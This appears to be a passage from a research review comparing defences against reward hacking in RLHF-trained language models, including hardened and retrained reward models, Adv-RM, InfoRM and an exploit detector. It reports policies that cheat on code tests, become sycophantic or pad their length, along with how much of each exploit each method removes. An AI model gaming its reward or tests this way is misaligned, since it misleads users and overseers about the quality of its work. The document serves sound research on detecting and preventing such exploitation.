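Pathmanathan and Huang attribute the better DPO policy to more accurate labels. Their retrained reward model gave fewer very low scores to the responses it rejected. When they read the responses behind this change, they found many had features the original reward model had wrongly learned to score highly. They didn't test this explanation separately, for example by changing only those labels.

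### A small gain with less drift

Tamber and colleagues trained policies against an ordinary reward model and against reward models hardened once with all four of their methods. The policies and reward models each had 8 billion parameters. Gemini 3 Flash compared the policies' responses to 1,774 prompts on a scale from −2 to 2, with each pair presented in both orders. The table gives the results for medium-strength hardening.

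| KL weight | Ordinary reward model against starting policy | Hardened reward model against starting policy | Hardened against ordinary | Hardened wins, ties and losses against ordinary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | +0.29 | +0.34 | +0.07 | 46.3%, 11.1%, 42.6% |
| 0.02 | +0.21 | +0.32 | +0.10 | 46.1%, 14.0%, 39.9% |

All the differences in average score are statistically significant, but the hardened model's advantage over the ordinary reward model is small. At a KL weight of 0.01, the hardened model's policy won 3.7 percentage points more comparisons than it lost, which is about 1.7 standard errors with 1,774 prompts. The significance test was one-sided and used the size of each preference as well as its direction, which helps to explain why this difference was significant. At a weight of 0.02, the lead was 6.2 points, or about 2.8 standard errors.

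The policies trained against hardened reward models also had a lower KL divergence per token. Developers would hope to see better quality with less drift if the reward model were harder to exploit. However, these runs may have ended before overoptimization began. With the ordinary reward model, halving the KL weight, which should let the policy move further, raised its lead over the starting policy from 0.21 to 0.29. If the judge is right, the extra movement was still improving the policy.

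Hardening also helped more where the KL penalty was stronger. It added 0.11 to the lead over the starting policy at a weight of 0.02, but only 0.05 at 0.01. Preventing overoptimization should help more at the lower weight, where the policy can move further from its starting point. The difference between 0.11 and 0.05 could be chance, but the pattern suggests that hardening mainly improved the scores of fairly ordinary responses.

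More accurate scoring explains at most part of this. Medium-strength hardening raised the reward model's average accuracy on two preference benchmarks from 66.9% to 67.8%. High-strength hardening raised it only to 67.1%, yet the policies trained with that model did about as well as those from medium-strength hardening. A run long enough for the ordinary policy's quality to fall visibly would show whether hardening also delays that fall.

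### The share of exploitation removed

Beigi and colleagues provide the most direct comparison between methods. They measured three kinds of exploitation: abandoning a correct answer when the user disagrees (sycophancy), writing overlong summaries, and cheating on code tests. Policy training usually makes all three more common. The share of this increase that a method removes is

(rate after PPO − rate with the method) / (rate after PPO − rate for the starting policy)

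The table shows how much of the exploitation added by ordinary PPO each method removes for Llama-3.1-8B. A method scores 0% if the policy exploits as much as it does after ordinary PPO, and 100% if it exploits no more than the starting policy. For example, the sycophancy rate is 67.6% after ordinary PPO, 47.6% with Adv-RM and 34.1% for the starting policy, so Adv-RM scores (67.6 − 47.6) / (67.6 − 34.1), or 60%. The length column applies the same formula to average token counts instead of rates.

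| Method | Sycophancy rate | Share removed | Code cheating rate | Share removed | Share of added length removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting policy | 34.1% | – | 3.8% | – | – |
| Ordinary PPO | 67.6% | 0% | 56.9% | 0% | 0% |
| PPO with a KL penalty | 53.8% | 41% | 43.7% | 25% | 40% |
| Average of several reward models | 49.8% | 53% | 40.6% | 31% | 61% |
| InfoRM | 43.7% | 71% | 36.1% | 39% | 68% |
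| Adv-RM | 47.6% | 60% | 36.4% | 39% | 72% |
| Reward model retrained on the Hacker's responses | 43.1% | 73% | 32.3% | 46% | 79% |
| Detector (the Auditor) | 36.4% | 93% | 18.4% | 73% | 92% |

The results are nearly the same for the other two policies, Llama-2-7B and Qwen-2.5-7B. Across all three, Adv-RM removed 57% to 60% of the added sycophancy and 37% to 39% of the added code cheating. Retraining on the Hacker's responses removed 70% to 75% of the added sycophancy and 44% to 46% of the added code cheating.

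A method could achieve these reductions by undoing part of the policy training, but it would lose a similar share of the benefits. On Llama-3.1-8B, ordinary PPO raised a helpfulness score from 44.8 to 79.2. Adv-RM's policy scored 72.8, so it kept 81% of that gain while removing 60% of the sycophancy PPO had added. The detector kept 98% of the gain. Retraining on the Hacker's responses kept 74%, the same as the KL penalty, but removed far more sycophancy.

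InfoRM, the method in *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, tries to filter out information that is irrelevant to human preferences. It doesn't use an attacker, and it removed at least as much sycophancy and code cheating as Adv-RM, but it kept only 59% of the helpfulness gain.

Beigi and colleagues attribute Adv-RM's weaker results to its two reward models learning the same biases from the same data. The attacker would then miss sycophantic answers that both models overrate. This explanation fits the finding that Adv-RM removed only 7 to 11 percentage points more exploitation than averaging several reward models did. Testing it properly would require rerunning Adv-RM with a second reward model trained on different data.

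These figures measure exploitation, which can increase while a policy improves overall. GPT-4o preferred the sycophantic PPO policy to the starting policy in 62% of comparisons. The PPO policy trained on coding tasks cheated 57% of the time but solved 37.1% of problems on held-out tests, up from 31.6%. Beigi and colleagues say coding performance collapsed below the starting policy's level during training, which is hard to reconcile with these final scores unless they used a different measure.

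### Whether retraining is only a one-time fix

In the comparison above, the detector removed more exploitation than retraining did, even though both learned from the Hacker's responses. Beigi and colleagues' explanation is that retraining the reward model is a one-time fix that the policy can eventually get around, whereas the detector checks rewards throughout training.

But they also freeze the detector before policy training begins, so training can find flaws in it just as it can in a retrained reward model.

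Their tests of simpler detectors also point to another explanation, which is how the detector is trained. The full detector trains with one loss term for telling genuine responses from exploits and a second that groups similar examples together internally. A detector trained without the second term still checks every reward but loses much of its advantage.

| Llama-3.1-8B policy trained with | Sycophancy | Answer length | Code cheating |
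|---|---|---|---|
| Full detector | 36.4% | 157 tokens | 18.4% |
| Detector without the second loss term | 40.6% | 181 tokens | 26.2% |
| Retrained reward model | 43.1% | 184 tokens | 32.3% |

The second loss term accounts for 63% of the full detector's lead over retraining on sycophancy, 89% on length and 56% on code cheating. Three other simplified detectors did worse than the retrained reward model on all three measures. Checking every reward is therefore not enough to beat retraining, and how the detector learns matters a lot. Retraining the reward model with a similar loss term might close part of the gap.

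It is still plausible that policies get around a retrained reward model. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, a policy trained against a reward model that had been retrained once found mostly different exploits. To test whether the detector avoids this problem, researchers would have to track exploitation under both methods over a much longer run. If this is why retraining is the weaker fix, exploitation should start low and climb later with retraining, but stay low with the detector.

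Beigi and colleagues retrained the reward model only once on the Hacker's responses. Since iterated RLHF kept improving for several rounds, their result may underestimate how much overoptimization a full loop can remove.

### Exploits and defences that carry over between tasks

Learning one exploit can make a policy more likely to use others. When Beigi and colleagues trained the Hacker only to cheat on code tests, its sycophancy rate rose from 36.2% to 58.7%. Training it only on sycophancy raised its code-cheating rate from 4.2% to 28.3%. A loop that searches for exploits on one kind of task may therefore also find flaws on others.

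Detection carried over less evenly between tasks. A detector trained on sycophancy exploits and tested on length exploits ranked genuine responses above exploits about three-quarters of the time, and one trained on length did about as well on sycophancy. Accuracy fell to between 55% and 62% when a detector was trained on code exploits and tested on another task, or the other way around. Guessing would give 50%.

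The next table applies the earlier formula to policies trained with these detectors. It uses Llama-2-7B's starting values, which match the ones given for this experiment.

| Detector trained on | Added sycophancy removed | Added length removed | Added code cheating removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 94% | 85% | 23% |
| Length | 84% | 93% | 17% |
| Code cheating | 49% | 51% | 73% |
| All three | 92% | 91% | 70% |

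A single detector trained on all three exploits performs only a few percentage points worse than a separate detector for each. That is encouraging for developers who don't know which exploit the policy will find.

The detector trained on code removed about half of the added sycophancy and length even though it could barely detect those exploits. In an unrelated test, a detector trained with randomly chosen bad examples ranked responses correctly only 58% of the time on average, yet it removed 55% of the added sycophancy and 33% of the added code cheating on Llama-3.1-8B.

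One likely reason is that a detector with uncertain predictions shrinks every reward. If its confidence is 0.5 for all responses and γ is 2, each reward falls to a quarter of its size. The KL penalty doesn't shrink, so its weight of 0.05 acts like a weight of 0.20. On Llama-2-7B, an ordinary KL penalty removed 40% of the added sycophancy and 23% of the added code cheating, close to what the near-useless detectors removed.

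Some of the apparent transfer may therefore come from a weaker reward signal instead of successful detection. Helpfulness scores would help distinguish the two, because a weaker reward usually lowers helpfulness too. The full detector's policy lost almost no helpfulness, so a weaker reward doesn't account for its main results.

These transfer results apply to the detector. A retrained reward model could behave differently, since retraining changes the scores themselves. Tamber and colleagues found partial transfer between text attacks, but this doesn't show whether it would, because they didn't compare tasks as different as coding and conversation.

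### Small models, automated judges and competing authors

The largest policies in these experiments have 8 billion parameters, far fewer than the leading models of 2026 are likely to have. Larger reward models may make fewer mistakes, but more capable policies can find subtler exploits. Beigi and colleagues cite evidence that exploitation becomes more strategic as models become more capable. So it's unclear whether the loop would remove a larger or smaller share of overoptimization as models grow, and developers of large models would need to measure this on their own systems.

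The policy results also depend heavily on automated judges. Bukharin and colleagues had people confirm their attacks but used judge models and a reward model to evaluate the trained policies. In a test by Beigi and colleagues, GPT-4 scored genuine responses 0.78 on average and exploits 0.34, so it detected many exploits but not all.

A judge that misses some exploits can make retraining look better or worse than it is. If policies trained without the loop use more exploits, the judge will overrate them most and understate the benefit of retraining. If retraining replaces an exploit that the judge detects with one that it misses, the judge will overstate the benefit. Human ratings of even a few hundred responses from each policy would show which error is larger.

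Researchers tend to report better results for their own methods than others find. Bukharin and colleagues report minimal overoptimization with Adv-RM in simulation, but when Beigi and colleagues ran Adv-RM, it left 40% of the added sycophancy and 61% of the added code cheating. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* reports that InfoRM fully eliminated reward hacking on two datasets of helpfulness prompts, but it left 29% of the added sycophancy in the later comparison.

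Different tasks could explain much of this, since a method may prevent gibberish well but sycophancy poorly. But each team also has more reason to tune its own method than a competitor's. The rerun by Beigi and colleagues is the closest of these experiments to an independent test of Adv-RM, but they were proposing an alternative to it.

The paper's figures for sycophancy also need checking. It reports that the detector wrongly rejects 6.8% of genuine responses and wrongly accepts 8.6% of exploits. With those error rates, the detector should rank a genuine response above an exploit at least 85% of the time, but the paper reports 82%. The figures may come from different test sets, since the error rates cover only high-scoring responses.

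A stronger replication would run several rounds of retraining and compare the result with a reward model trained on the same number of new, ordinary preference pairs. This would separate the benefit of training on exploits from the benefit of extra data. Researchers would train policies against both reward models until quality clearly fell, have people rate the policies' outputs at equal KL divergence, and count exploits that neither reward model had seen in training.
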